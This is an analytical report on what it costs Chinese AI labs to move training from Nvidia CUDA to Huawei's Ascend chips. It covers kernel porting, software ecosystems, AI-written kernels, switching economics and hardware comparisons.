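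Even a program that adds two lists of a million numbers shows the difference. In CUDA, an engineer writes the instructions for a single thread, which reads number i from each list, adds the two, and writes the result. The GPU then runs a million such threads, and the program doesn't have to split the lists or manage working memory. In Ascend C, the engineer first cuts the lists into pieces, called tiles, that fit in the vector core's 192-kilobyte working memory, the Unified Buffer. The program copies a tile of each list into this memory, adds the tiles with one call, and copies the result out. The two input tiles and the result each need a buffer there, and loading the next tiles during the addition requires a second set of three. Each of the six buffers can hold at most 32 kilobytes, or 8,192 four-byte numbers.

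An Ascend kernel also comes in two parts. *CANNBot-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei, describes a program on the server's ordinary processor that decides how to divide the data into tiles, and a second program on the Ascend chip that does the computation. Both programs must use the same size and position for every tile. Before a lab can use the kernel, an engineer must package it, install it in CANN and connect it to Python.

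Huawei has moved closer to Nvidia's design with the Ascend 950. Each of its vector cores can run up to 2,048 threads in warps of 32, the same numbers as on an Nvidia multiprocessor. But Pan and colleagues use these threads only for operations that fetch data from unpredictable memory locations. The matrix units take the same basic instructions as before, so engineers still have to feed them through explicit buffers. The 950 also has a new way of keeping data in registers, the fastest storage on the chip, so engineers may need to rework kernels from older Ascend chips to get the best speed.

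### Porting an attention kernel

Attention is the operation through which a language model relates each token to the others. For every token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. Collected into matrices Q, K and V, they give

attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where d is the length of a query. The product QKᵀ gives a score for each pair of tokens, and dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by V gives the weighted average of the values.

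In PyTorch this can be a single function call, and the same call works on Ascend once the device name is changed. The trained parameters also carry over, since they are only numbers. The call's speed depends on the kernel that runs it.

A kernel that followed the formula literally would spend most of its time moving data to and from memory. For a text of 100,000 tokens, QKᵀ contains ten billion scores, or 20 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a model repeats the calculation many times in every layer. Modern kernels therefore use FlashAttention, which processes the keys and values in blocks and never stores the full table of scores.

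Softmax complicates this because each weight depends on the whole row. The weight of score s is eˢ divided by the sum of these exponentials over the row. Because eˢ overflows a 32-bit floating-point number when s is above about 88, kernels first subtract the row's largest score from every score, which leaves the weights unchanged. But a kernel that works in blocks has not yet read the whole row, so it keeps a running maximum m, a running sum ℓ and a running output O. When a block raises the maximum to m′, the kernel multiplies the old ℓ and O by e^(m − m′) before adding the block's contribution.

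Suppose a row has two scores, 2 and 4, in separate blocks, with values v₁ and v₂. After the first block, m = 2, ℓ = 1 and O = v₁. The second block raises the maximum to 4, so the kernel multiplies the old ℓ and O by e⁻² ≈ 0.135, then adds 1 to ℓ and v₂ to O. Now ℓ = 1.135 and O = 0.135v₁ + v₂. Dividing O by ℓ gives 0.119v₁ + 0.881v₂, the same result as the ordinary formula.

This mathematics is the same on both chips. On a Hopper GPU, the units that multiply matrices leave the scores in the registers of the same multiprocessor, where ordinary threads can apply the softmax. On Ascend, each block passes through four stages, as Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *AMLA*, another paper from Huawei, set out:

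1. A cube core multiplies the queries by a block of keys.
2. Vector cores apply the softmax to the scores.
3. A cube core multiplies the weights by the block of values.
4. Vector cores rescale the old output and add the new part.

The cube and vector cores have separate memories, so all data passed between them goes through the chip's global memory. An engineer has to rewrite the kernel to account for these transfers.

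The tiles have to change as well. A cube core on the Ascend 910 has a 64-kilobyte buffer for each of the two matrices it multiplies. Liao and colleagues chose tiles of up to 128 by 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, a 128-by-128 tile takes 32 kilobytes, half the buffer, so the next tile can load into the other half. Tile sizes from a CUDA kernel would be of little use here because they suit a different chip's memories.

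The fourth stage caused the most trouble. Liao and colleagues were writing a kernel for the form of attention that DeepSeek's V3 uses. Its running output for 128 queries is a table of 128 by 512 numbers, which takes up 256 kilobytes at four bytes per number. Ascend has two vector cores for each cube core, so each vector core would need 128 of its 192 kilobytes of local memory for the output, leaving too little for everything else. A straightforward kernel therefore has to fetch the output from global memory for every block, rescale it and write it back.

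DeepSeek had a similar problem on Nvidia's chips. Its FlashMLA kernel handles 64 queries at a time instead of 128, and alternates between two halves of the output to keep the matrix units busy. Liao and colleagues found a different solution for Ascend that uses the way computers store numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number includes an exponent, which sets the power of two that the rest is multiplied by. Adding 3 to the exponent of 1.5 multiplies it by 2³ and gives 12. Multiplying by 2ⁿ is the same as treating the stored bits as an integer and adding n × 2²³. Ascend can do this addition directly in global memory, so the output no longer has to be moved to the vector cores and back.

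The correction factor e^(m − m′) is rarely an exact power of two, so the kernel uses the nearest power of two for the addition and puts the remaining factor, between about 0.7 and 1.4, into the softmax weights.

An engineer then has to order the work so that the two kinds of core run at the same time. While the vector cores apply the softmax to one block, the cube cores should be multiplying matrices for another. *FastAttention* (2024), an earlier adaptation of FlashAttention to Ascend, also aimed for this overlap but found that small blocks forced the two kinds of core to exchange data too often, so it gave the cube cores larger blocks and the vector cores smaller ones. Liao and colleagues complete a few stages before the main loop begins, so that neither kind of core has to wait for the other during the loop.

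The last task is to check the kernel's numerical accuracy. Two correct kernels rarely give identical results because computers round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the machine works from left to right and 1 if it cancels the two large numbers before adding 1. Liao and colleagues compared their kernel with a slow, precise calculation on an ordinary processor, using 100 random samples from each of twelve kinds of input. In a typical case the error was 0.178%, compared with 0.177% for a standard FlashAttention method. A lab would also have to check that errors of this size do not build up over thousands of training steps.

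The resulting kernel reached up to 86.8% of the Ascend 910's theoretical speed, while the GPU in the comparison, whose specifications match an H800, reached 67.4% on the same task. The GPU still finished first, in 1,314 microseconds against the Ascend chip's 1,427, because its theoretical speed is higher. Across all the settings Liao and colleagues measured, Ascend took 4% to 17% longer. Software can therefore bring an Ascend chip close to a Hopper GPU's speed on an important operation, at least when Huawei's own specialists write it.

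But this kernel is for inference. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to correct the queries, keys and values and takes five matrix multiplications per block instead of two. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips, shows that the backward pass can be much harder to run efficiently. V4 uses sparse attention, which selects only some of the earlier tokens for each query. Its backward kernel took about 17% of all computing time, more than any other kernel, but the chips' vector units were calculating for less than 10% of that time. Most of the rest was spent moving data and working out addresses. The institute's engineers used an AI agent to rewrite the kernel, which made it at most 1.24 times as fast.

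### Code that runs but runs slowly

PyTorch code that carries over unchanged can also perform badly. Unless someone has supplied a combined kernel, PyTorch breaks a formula into elementary operations and starts a kernel for each one. Each kernel reads its input from memory and writes its output back, even when the next kernel uses that output.

*SLAI T-Rex* counted 206,503 kernels in one training step on the chips that it profiled. About 40,000 of them only converted numbers from one format to another. For a short function called limited SwiGLU, the engineers replaced 5,376 kernel calls with 896 calls to a combined kernel, which cut the time from 1.48 seconds to 0.17.

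PyTorch would also split up the same code on an Nvidia GPU, but someone has often already written the combined kernel for Nvidia, or PyTorch's own compiler can generate one. On Ascend, the lab more often has to write it itself.

### Language, libraries and people

People who speak of "CUDA's dominance" usually mean the CUDA language, the libraries Nvidia and others have tuned over many years, and the many engineers who know both.

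The programming language is probably the least important difference. Ascend C is based on C++, as CUDA is, and a good kernel engineer can learn it. The attention example was difficult mainly because the engineers had to understand the chip, and it would have been as hard in any language that gave them full control.

The libraries matter more, though Huawei's are not weak everywhere. In the V4-Pro training run, Huawei's standard matrix multiplication kernels kept the cube units busy 85% to 95% of the time. The slow parts were new operations DeepSeek had designed for its model. Every new kind of attention requires more kernel writing, and DeepSeek, like most labs, first needs a fast kernel for the chips it uses for research. When those chips are Nvidia's, the Ascend version comes later. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), also from Huawei, acknowledges that new models and number formats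 now appear faster than people can write Ascend kernels by hand.

Huawei counts four million Ascend developers, according to GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026), but the figure does not show how many of them can write a fast kernel. Language models' attempts to write kernels give an indirect measure, because the models learn from published code. In evaluations that Pan and colleagues cite, models produced a correct CUDA kernel on the first attempt in 44% to 53% of cases, and a correct Ascend C kernel in at most 2.1%. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference largely to how little Ascend code is public, though some of it may reflect how hard Ascend C is.

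The number of engineers and the quality of the libraries also depend on each other. Tom's Hardware argued in 2025 that developers learn a platform when many people own the chips, and that customers buy the chips when the software is good. Nvidia had millions of GPUs in use before language models became a large business, while Huawei has to build its customer base and its software at the same time.

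### Opening CANN's source code

Until the summer of 2025, Huawei supplied most of CANN without its source code. An engineer who found that an Ascend kernel was slow or gave wrong results had to report the problem to Huawei and wait. In August 2025, Huawei announced that it would make CANN open source, as Xinhua's *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem* (2025) reported. In *Ascend* (2025), Huawei promised to release the source code of all CANN operators by the end of September and the code for Ascend C and the graph engine in December. By February 2026, the company described the release as complete.

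The Digital Insider's *Huawei details open-source AI development roadmap at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) quotes the company's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, as saying that Huawei would open only the interfaces of its compiler and virtual instruction set. In August 2026 Huawei went further and released AscendNPU IR, the intermediate code on which its BiSheng compiler is based, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend*. The release makes it easier for outsiders to write compilers for Ascend chips.

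Huawei's *CANN Open Software License Agreement Version 2.0* is much narrower than an ordinary open-source licence. It allows people to change and distribute the code only for systems that use Huawei's AI processors, so an engineer at Cambricon could not adapt a CANN kernel for that company's chips. Huawei can also end the licence of anyone who takes legal action claiming that the software infringes their intellectual property.

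Open code helps a lab that has already decided to use Ascend, because its engineers can find faults and modify existing kernels, but it does not make CUDA code run on Ascend. Closed code does not seem to have held Nvidia back. *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (2026) notes that cuDNN, one of Nvidia's most important libraries, is still closed. Developers accept this because the library is fast and they rarely need to change it.

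### Triton and TileLang

A more direct way to reduce dependence on CUDA is to write kernels in a language that works on several makes of chip. The best known is OpenAI's Triton. An engineer writes Python-like code describing what should happen to a tile of data, and the compiler decides how to divide the work among threads and when to move data. Huawei maintains a Triton compiler for its Ascend chips, called Triton-Ascend. PyTorch's compiler also generates Triton code, so a good Triton compiler for Ascend would help even labs that never write kernels themselves.

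On Nvidia's chips, Triton code runs only slightly slower than the best hand-written code. *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* reports a usual loss of 5% to 15% for work limited by memory speed. The loss on Ascend can be far greater. In the V4-Pro project, engineers rewrote four Triton kernels in Ascend C, although the kernels already gave correct results on the 910C.

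| Kernel | Triton (microseconds) | Ascend C (microseconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, forward | 2,307 | 309 | 7.5 times |
| Normalisation, backward | 3,318 | 439 | 7.6 times |
| Small matrix product, forward | 160 | 76 | 2.1 times |
| Small matrix product, backward | 510 | 270 | 1.9 times |

Much of the gain in the normalisation kernels came from dividing the work better. The Triton version ran on Ascend but split the job into 4,096 pieces, which would suit a GPU with its many threads. The Ascend C version split it into 48, one for each vector core.

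These figures probably overstate the typical loss, because the engineers chose kernels that were slowing down their training run and also switched to a smaller number format for the two matrix products. Engineers can recover some of the loss while still using Triton. The same team's AI agent retuned 14 Triton kernels for Ascend and made them about twice as fast on average.

Triton can also work well on a chip that is not a GPU. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication kernels in Triton exceed 80% of the hardware limit on MTIA, Meta's own accelerator, and match expert code in a lower-level language. To achieve this, Meta had to extend the language, which makes the code less portable. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) observes that even among GPUs, the same Triton kernel can be fast on one vendor's GPUs and slow on another's until someone tunes it.

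TileLang, a newer language, gives the engineer more control over where data goes and the order of the work, which should suit Ascend because those decisions matter so much there. DeepSeek included TileLang kernels with its V3.2 model in 2025, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) describes them as designed to work on chips from several makers. When a leading lab writes its new operations in TileLang from the start, a chip maker can concentrate on improving one compiler instead of translating each kernel from CUDA. But no published measurements compare TileLang on Ascend with hand-written Ascend C across a full training run.

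Nvidia is adopting the same approach with cuTile, a language within CUDA that lets engineers describe work in tiles (*TileBench*, 2026). Engineers who like writing kernels this way can therefore do so without leaving Nvidia.

### vLLM and FlagOS

Other projects try to reduce dependence on any one chip by sharing the software above the kernels. vLLM, a popular open-source program for running trained models, groups users' requests and manages memory. Huawei has contributed a plug-in mechanism that lets other chips connect to it. Hu Ting, an inference specialist at Huawei, compared the mechanism to a universal socket, Chi and Xu report. A company that already uses vLLM can keep most of its serving system when it moves to Ascend.

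The plug-in still needs fast Ascend kernels. *Xe-Forge* (2026) notes that vLLM relies on hand-written Triton kernels for attention and other demanding operations. vLLM is also built for inference, so the plug-in does not help a lab move its pre-training to Ascend.

FlagOS, a more ambitious project from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is a complete set of open-source software for many makes of chip. It includes FlagGems, a library of common operations written mostly in Triton. Chi and Xu report that FlagOS supports 35 chips from 21 companies, and that developers can adapt a new model to 12 of those chips within a day.

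Adapting a model in a day is impressive, but "adapt" can mean only that the model runs and gives correct answers. Chi and Xu give no speeds, and the Triton results on the 910C show that a correct kernel can still take seven times as long as necessary. A slow first version may be good enough for a company that wants to offer a new model to customers quickly, but the same slowness in a pre-training run on thousands of chips would multiply the cost.

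### Kernels written by AI

Language models may do more to close the gap than any of these projects. They did poorly at writing Ascend C on a first attempt in evaluations from 2025 and early 2026, but newer models may already do better. Models also improve greatly with more help. *AscendCraft* (Wen, Ge and Xu, 2026) had a model write kernels in a simpler intermediate language and then translated them into Ascend C. Of the generated kernels, 46.2% were at least as fast as PyTorch's standard execution.

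CAKE, Huawei's system for writing Ascend kernels, gives existing language models instructions about Ascend and has them write a kernel. It then compiles the kernel, runs it on the chip and returns any errors to the model for another attempt. Pan and colleagues tested CAKE on the 53 operations in CANN Bench, using an Ascend 950. The kernels passed all 1,060 public test cases and 4,167 of the 4,240 hidden ones, and ran on average 1.33 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline.

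That baseline is ordinary PyTorch on Ascend, not the best code an expert could write. The results also combine the best kernel for each operation from several rounds of testing, so a single run might do worse. The hardest group, which includes sparse attention, averaged 63 out of 100 on the hidden cases, compared with 92 for the easiest. Even so, these kernels work, whereas hardly any did a year earlier.

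A single kernel can still take a lot of effort. In one example from the paper, CAKE worked for 20 rounds on an operation called EngramGateFusion, for which Huawei had no optimised kernel. It tried 36 versions and called the language model 1,037 times. The kernel's running time fell by 47%, but the finished version still took on average 12.6 times as long as the theoretical minimum, an optimistic limit that no real kernel is likely to reach.

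The kernel then failed 12 of 20 official tests on a 910C, an Ascend chip with 40 vector cores. CAKE had developed it on a 910B2, which has 48. On the new chip, the program that divided the data and the program that processed it used different layouts for the vector core's memory. CAKE fixed this by making both programs take the layout from one shared file, and the kernel passed all 20 tests. An AI system can do this kind of work without an expert in Ascend C, but it has to test its code on the actual chips, including every version the lab intends to train on.

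## What it costs a lab to switch

When a lab leaves Nvidia, its engineers have to write new kernels and port the rest of its code, which may delay its next model. Even after the port, each training run may need more chip-hours because the new software uses the hardware less efficiently. Training on an unfamiliar cluster is also more likely to fail after weeks of computation.

A lab that switches from Nvidia chips pays once to port its software, but it pays for lost efficiency on every training run. The best-known estimate combines these two costs, which makes it a poor guide to whether switching is worthwhile.

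### The August 2026 estimates

In the South China Morning Post's article of 10 August, one researcher estimated that moving an established operation to Ascend would add at least 50% to a project's time and expense. *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* says the newspaper's easy case, a model like DeepSeek's, might need only a few developers and several extra weeks; Observatorio Global UDLAP estimates about a month. The newspaper's hard case could occupy roughly ten engineers for more than half a year. Observatorio Global UDLAP expects Moonshot's Kimi K3, its example of a hard case, to need over six months of work from a large team.

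These estimates are opinions from interviews, not measurements from an actual migration, and they are hard to reconcile. About six months separated Moonshot's K2.5 from K3. An extra six months would double a project of that length, while an extra month would add a sixth. The 50% figure lies between the two, so it may be a rough average, or the researcher may have been thinking of longer projects.

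Both summaries say the two cases differ because DeepSeek's models are open source and the harder ones are closed. "Closed" must refer to something other than the weights, since DeepSeek and Moonshot both publish theirs. To pre-train such a model on other chips, a team also needs the training code, which feeds in the text, divides the model among thousands of chips, calculates corrections to the weights and saves copies of the model in case of a fault.

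Moonshot's training code is closed only to outsiders. If the hard estimate is for an outside team, such as a cloud company's engineers, having to reconstruct that code could explain much of the half-year. If the estimate is for Moonshot itself, "closed" can only mean that Moonshot would get less help. DeepSeek has published some of its kernels, and engineers at Huawei and the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute have written Ascend versions of operations that DeepSeek's models use. A lab whose model is similar to DeepSeek's can build on that work, whereas Moonshot would have to do more of it alone.

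The easy estimate still looks optimistic for pre-training. The Shenzhen institute only continued training DeepSeek-V4-Pro from its published weights, yet its engineers rewrote or retuned well over a dozen kernels to speed up the run. A few developers might get such a model working correctly in a month, but getting it to train efficiently on thousands of chips takes more work.

### What companies and data centres reported in 2025

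In May 2025 an executive at a leading Chinese technology company told the Financial Times that switching to Huawei would disrupt AI development for about three months. The newspaper's article, *Chinese tech groups prepare for AI future without Nvidia*, described porting code from CUDA to CANN as extremely time-consuming and said companies often needed Huawei's engineers to help debug and optimise it. Huawei had not yet opened CANN's source code, so customers could fix less themselves. The estimate is dated, but it falls between the easy and hard cases of August 2026. *China tech companies scramble to ditch Nvidia as Washington tightens export controls*, a Tom's Hardware summary of the same article, adds that deployments would be much easier once a company had migrated. If so, most of the disruption would occur during the first migration.

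Publicly funded data centres had less choice about switching. According to Zafar, the 50% quota for domestic chips had become mandatory nationwide by August 2025, and operators were struggling to make models trained on Nvidia chips work on Huawei's. They also had trouble combining the two makes in one facility, according to PC Gamer's article on the quota. CUDA programs cannot run on Huawei's Ascend chips, so a mixed centre can have a queue for one make while the other sits idle.

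Operators face a different problem from labs because they usually don't own their customers' code and can't rewrite it. The complaints show that moving software was difficult in 2025, even for finished models, but not what it would cost DeepSeek or Moonshot.

The government has since gone beyond the quota. *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (Reuters, via Free Malaysia Today, November 2025) reports that new data centre projects with any state funding may use only domestic chips. Regulators told projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The new centres won't have to run two platforms, but anyone who wants to train a model there must first port their code to domestic chips.

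### Is the 50% one-off or recurring?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the answer. Let C be the cost of one training run on Nvidia chips, and N the number of runs the lab expects to make before it has to change platform again. Suppose that Chinese computing power is cheaper by a fraction p, and that each run on it needs a fraction s more computing and engineering than it would on Nvidia. F is the one-off cost of the port and D is the cost of the delay. Switching pays if

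N·C > N·C(1 − p)(1 + s) + F + D.

If the 50% recurs, s = 0.5, and each run on Chinese chips costs 1.5 × (1 − p) times as much as on Nvidia. Chinese chips are then cheaper only if the discount, p, is more than a third. With a smaller discount, every run costs more than it would on Nvidia, so the lab never recovers the cost of the port.

If the 50% is a one-off cost, F is half of C and s is zero. With a 20% discount and, for now, no cost from delay, the condition becomes N > 0.8N + 0.5, or N > 2.5, so switching saves money overall from the third run.

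| Discount on Chinese computing (p) | If the 50% is one-off, switching pays from | If the 50% recurs, each run costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | the sixth run | 35% more than on Nvidia |
| 20% | the third run | 20% more |
| 30% | the second run | 5% more |
| 40% | the second run | 10% less |

Some of the cost almost certainly recurs. Tech Buzz China estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the raw computing speed of the Ascend 950DT, a version of the 950, but gets eight to ten times as much training done. A lab would therefore need 1.6 to 2 times as much theoretical computing power on Ascend for the same run, which puts s between 0.6 and 1. Chinese computing power would have to be 38% to 50% cheaper for the lab to break even on each run.

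That estimate was modelled, not measured in a side-by-side test. It relies partly on the roughly 30% utilisation Huawei reported for a carefully tuned run of its own Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The estimate also includes losses from slow links and faulty machines, so software is not responsible for all of it.

Engineers can reduce the recurring loss. Chi and Xu report that China Telecom and Huawei raised training speed by 15% to 30% on a cluster of Ascend 910C chips by optimising the training system and adapting the model to the hardware. An improvement of that size would cut a 50% overhead to between 15% and 30%. A lab that plans many runs can therefore justify spending more on the port at the start.

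A lab that ports its code to Ascend has to keep updating it, because each new kind of attention needs new kernels. If the lab also keeps its Nvidia chips, it has to write and test those kernels for both. Labs that stay with Nvidia also have to retune kernels when they move from Hopper to Blackwell, but they can keep more of the old code.

### Whether Chinese computing is cheaper at all

A cheaper chip saves a lab money only if it also costs less for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI estimates that an Ascend 950 has roughly half the performance of an H100. If it sold for 60% of the H100's price, a lab would pay about 20% more for the same amount of computing.

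Switching to Huawei's Ascend chips may not save a lab money. In an investor call that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that training a model on the scale of the largest current ones would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s, according to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei's AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*. By that estimate, a lab would save money only if each Ascend 950 cost less than a quarter as much as a GB300. At a higher price, every such run would cost more than it would on Nvidia chips, even if porting the lab's code cost nothing.

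But Chinese labs may not be able to get Nvidia chips at normal prices. In the disputed documents about Moonshot, the rent is roughly 4.5 times the American rate. If switching to Ascend chips added a recurring overhead of 50%, a lab facing that rent could pay up to three times the American rate for equivalent Ascend computing and still break even on each run. One small, disputed deal isn't a market price, but it shows how scarcity can make an expensive alternative worthwhile. A lab that can't get Nvidia chips at any price must either train on Chinese chips or not train at all.

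### The risk of a failed run

A failed training run wastes computing power and can set a lab back by months. If one run in five fails halfway through, the lab wastes on average half a run for every four it completes, which adds 12.5% to its computing bill. Runs also fail on Nvidia chips, so only the difference in failure rates counts as a cost of switching.

Labs publish too little about failures for anyone to estimate that difference well. Huawei says it has cut daily training failures by 70%, but Tech Buzz China notes that it gave no starting figure. In the best-known case, DeepSeek reportedly gave up trying to train R2 on Ascend chips after the problems that Tom's Hardware describes. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also attributes a delay in DeepSeek's next model to its use of Huawei's chips. Labs that know this history may give the risk more weight than its average cost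 suggests, especially if they can afford only one large run at a time.

### Why wages are not the main cost

Ten engineers working for half a year would cost $2.5 million, at a generous $500,000 a year each. Unemployment Labs estimates that the chips that trained Kimi K3 would cost $150 million to $200 million. Some clusters cost far more. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) describes a proposed $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance.

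A fairer calculation counts only the part of a cluster's life that one model uses. If $175 million worth of chips last four years, a run of two and a half months accounts for about $9 million. Tech Buzz China estimates that the final run may be a fifth or less of the computing a new model requires, because the lab also needs computing for experiments and post-training. The whole project would then use at least $45 million worth of computing, and a 50% increase would add about $23 million. For wages to explain an increase of this size, the ten engineers would each have to earn about $4.5 million a year.

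So if ten engineers is roughly right, most of the 50% must come from extra machine time. This could include time when the cluster sits idle. If a lab bought Ascend chips for the same $175 million and could not train on them during the half-year port, it would lose about $22 million worth of their useful life.

The wage bill understates what the engineers are worth to the lab, because few people can write fast kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips, and those who spend half a year porting old code are not working on the next model. Huawei bears some of the cost when it sends its own engineers to help.

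### What a delay is worth

Chinese labs release new models every few months. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, an improved V4-Flash at the end of July and V4.1-Flash in September. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October. A lab that spent an extra half a year moving its training to other chips could miss one or two releases. Raschka's comparison put K3.1 Pro about three months behind the closed American models, so a successor released six months late would be about nine months behind if the American labs kept up their pace.

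Nobody has measured what a late model would cost a lab in customers or investment, but it could easily be more than the cost of the hardware. Investors valued Moonshot at $35 billion in the summer of 2026, according to Tech Buzz China. If a late model reduced that value by just 1%, the company's owners would lose $350 million, about twice the price of the cluster behind K3. Even a much smaller loss would delay the point at which switching breaks even. If switching has a one-off cost of half a run and brings a 20% discount on each run, the lab breaks even on the third run. A delay that cost as much as one whole run would move that to the eighth.

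A few engineers can port a lab's code using a small Ascend cluster while everyone else continues working on Nvidia chips. The port then delays the next model only if it takes longer than the other preparations.

Delivery times may matter more than porting the software. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank Investment Banking Group, told Kok and colleagues that buyers such as DeepSeek have to wait more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. In that time, a lab with a few test machines could finish even the hard port that the South China Morning Post described, so the software work would not add to the delay.

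Staying with Nvidia can cause delays too. American rules that took effect on 19 November make it harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips abroad, and overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of their AI computing power. On 18 November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that reduced access could make a future version of the company's Hunyuan model take longer to develop. D in the formula should therefore be the delay from switching minus the delay from staying, which could be negative for a lab that depends on rented chips overseas.

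### How the cost could fall

The porting estimates are for a lab switching in 2026 and could quickly become outdated. Once one lab finds the faults in Huawei's software and publishes fast kernels, others can reuse the work. If that cut the one-off cost from half the cost of a training run to a tenth, a lab with a 20% discount and no recurring overhead would save money from its first run. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang expects Nvidia's advantage from CUDA to erode and was cautiously optimistic about training on Huawei's chips. AI systems that write kernels could lower the cost even for labs whose models have unusual designs.

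So far, labs have shared more software for inference than for training. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models on Ascend chips. DeepInfer helps companies run DeepSeek's models, but a lab that wants to train on Ascend chips would still need backward kernels and a training system that can keep thousands of chips synchronised. The kernels DeepSeek publishes are also most useful to labs whose models resemble its own.

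A lab could reduce the work of porting its code by choosing a different Chinese chip. Yicai's *Hard-Tech AI Leaders Post Earnings Beat* (2026) reports that Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker, says its chips are highly compatible with CUDA and that this greatly reduces the cost of migration. The company has built a cluster of 10,000 cards and is working on one of 100,000. It also claims it can support most new models on the day they are released, which suggests that its software is good for inference but doesn't show how efficiently a large training run would work. Compatibility with CUDA also lowers only F and doesn't make a slower chip faster.

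Each lab has a reason to wait for another to switch first, because it may be able to use the other lab's work. The first lab pays to port its software and risks a failed training run, while its rivals get much of the benefit without the delay. DeepSeek has more reason than most to go first, because its close ties with Huawei help it obtain scarce chips. Moonshot has no comparable arrangement on record. If DeepSeek relies mainly on Huawei's platform by 2028, as Shan and Patel expect, Moonshot could save a good deal of money by switching after it.

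## How much the chips themselves explain

Even if a lab could port its code to Huawei's Ascend chips without any effort, it would still have to train on slower chips and would probably have to wait for them. The hardware gap depends on which Nvidia chips the lab would otherwise use, because Huawei is far behind Nvidia's newest generation but fairly close to the previous one.

### The chips on paper

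An accelerator works faster when it stores each number in fewer bits. Labs traditionally trained in 16-bit formats but now do much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, while 4-bit formats are mainly for inference. The table lists computing speeds as theoretical peaks, in trillions of operations per second, and link speeds in one direction only.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
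| 16-bit speed | 752 | 547 | 989 | 989 | 2,250 |
| 8-bit speed | No native 8-bit floating point | 1,034 | 1,979 | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| 4-bit speed | None | 2,007 | None | None | 9,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 128 | 144 | 80 | 141 | 192 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Links to other chips (terabytes a second) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Power (watts) | 700 | – | 700 | 700 | 1,000 |

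Nvidia's figures come from Nvidia itself, but customers have used these chips for years. The 950DT figures are Huawei's claims about the best version of a chip it scheduled for the last quarter of 2026. Figures for the 910C vary. Blablová and Rahman put its link speed at 540 gigabytes a second, while Epoch AI has since settled on about 400.

In DeepSeek's own tests, the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance. Blablová and Rahman apply that share to the H100's theoretical speed and get 593 trillion operations a second for the 910C. But H100s reach only 700 to 750 trillion in practice, and 60% of that would be 420 to 450 trillion.

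The 950DT is more than a quarter slower than the 910C at 16-bit precision and faster only at lower precision. Epoch AI plausibly attributes this to smaller dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Each chip contains two, and Huawei shrank them from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which has more trouble producing large dies without flaws.

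The 910C looks adequate next to a Hopper chip. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the H100's computing speed but links of only about 0.2 terabytes a second. About 2,700 910Cs would match them at 16-bit precision and have links twice as fast. V3 used 8-bit arithmetic, however, which would raise the number of 910Cs needed. Peak speeds therefore do little to explain why Alibaba and Zhipu, whose newest readable models show traces of Hopper use, did not train those models on Ascend. Software, reliability and the Nvidia chips they already had are better explanations.

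A lab that can get Blackwell chips gives up much more by switching. The B200 is three times as fast as the 910C at 16-bit precision and more than four times as fast as the 950DT at either 16 or 8 bits. The 950DT's lower price doesn't make up the difference. Assuming $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, Epoch AI calculates that the B300 gives 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing per dollar. The two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but that matters more for inference than for pre-training.

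### Why training needs fast links

The copies of a model exchange their corrections, called gradients, once per training step. Many recent models also require chips to exchange data far more often, within each step. These models are mixtures of experts, in which many layers contain a large number of separate blocks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. No single chip can hold all the experts, so at each of these layers the numbers that represent a token have to travel to the chips with the right experts and back.

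DeepSeek-V3 represents each token as 7,168 numbers and sends it to eight experts in each of 58 layers. At two bytes per number, the eight copies take up about 115 kilobytes, and the results sent back take up the same amount. The total over 58 layers is about 13 megabytes. Gradients then travel the same route in reverse, which doubles the total to about 27 megabytes per token if all eight experts are on other chips.

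At 35% utilisation, a 910C would need about 0.84 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. Sending the data would take

27 megabytes ÷ 400 gigabytes per second ≈ 0.07 milliseconds

over the links in Huawei's large CloudMatrix system. Blablová and Rahman give PCIe 4.0, an ordinary server connection, as the 910C's standard link outside that system. It carries about 32 gigabytes a second each way, so the transfer would take 0.84 milliseconds, as long as the arithmetic itself. If the chip had to wait for the data, training would take twice as long. Engineers reduce the wait by computing on one batch while another is in transit, and by keeping experts that work together close to each other.

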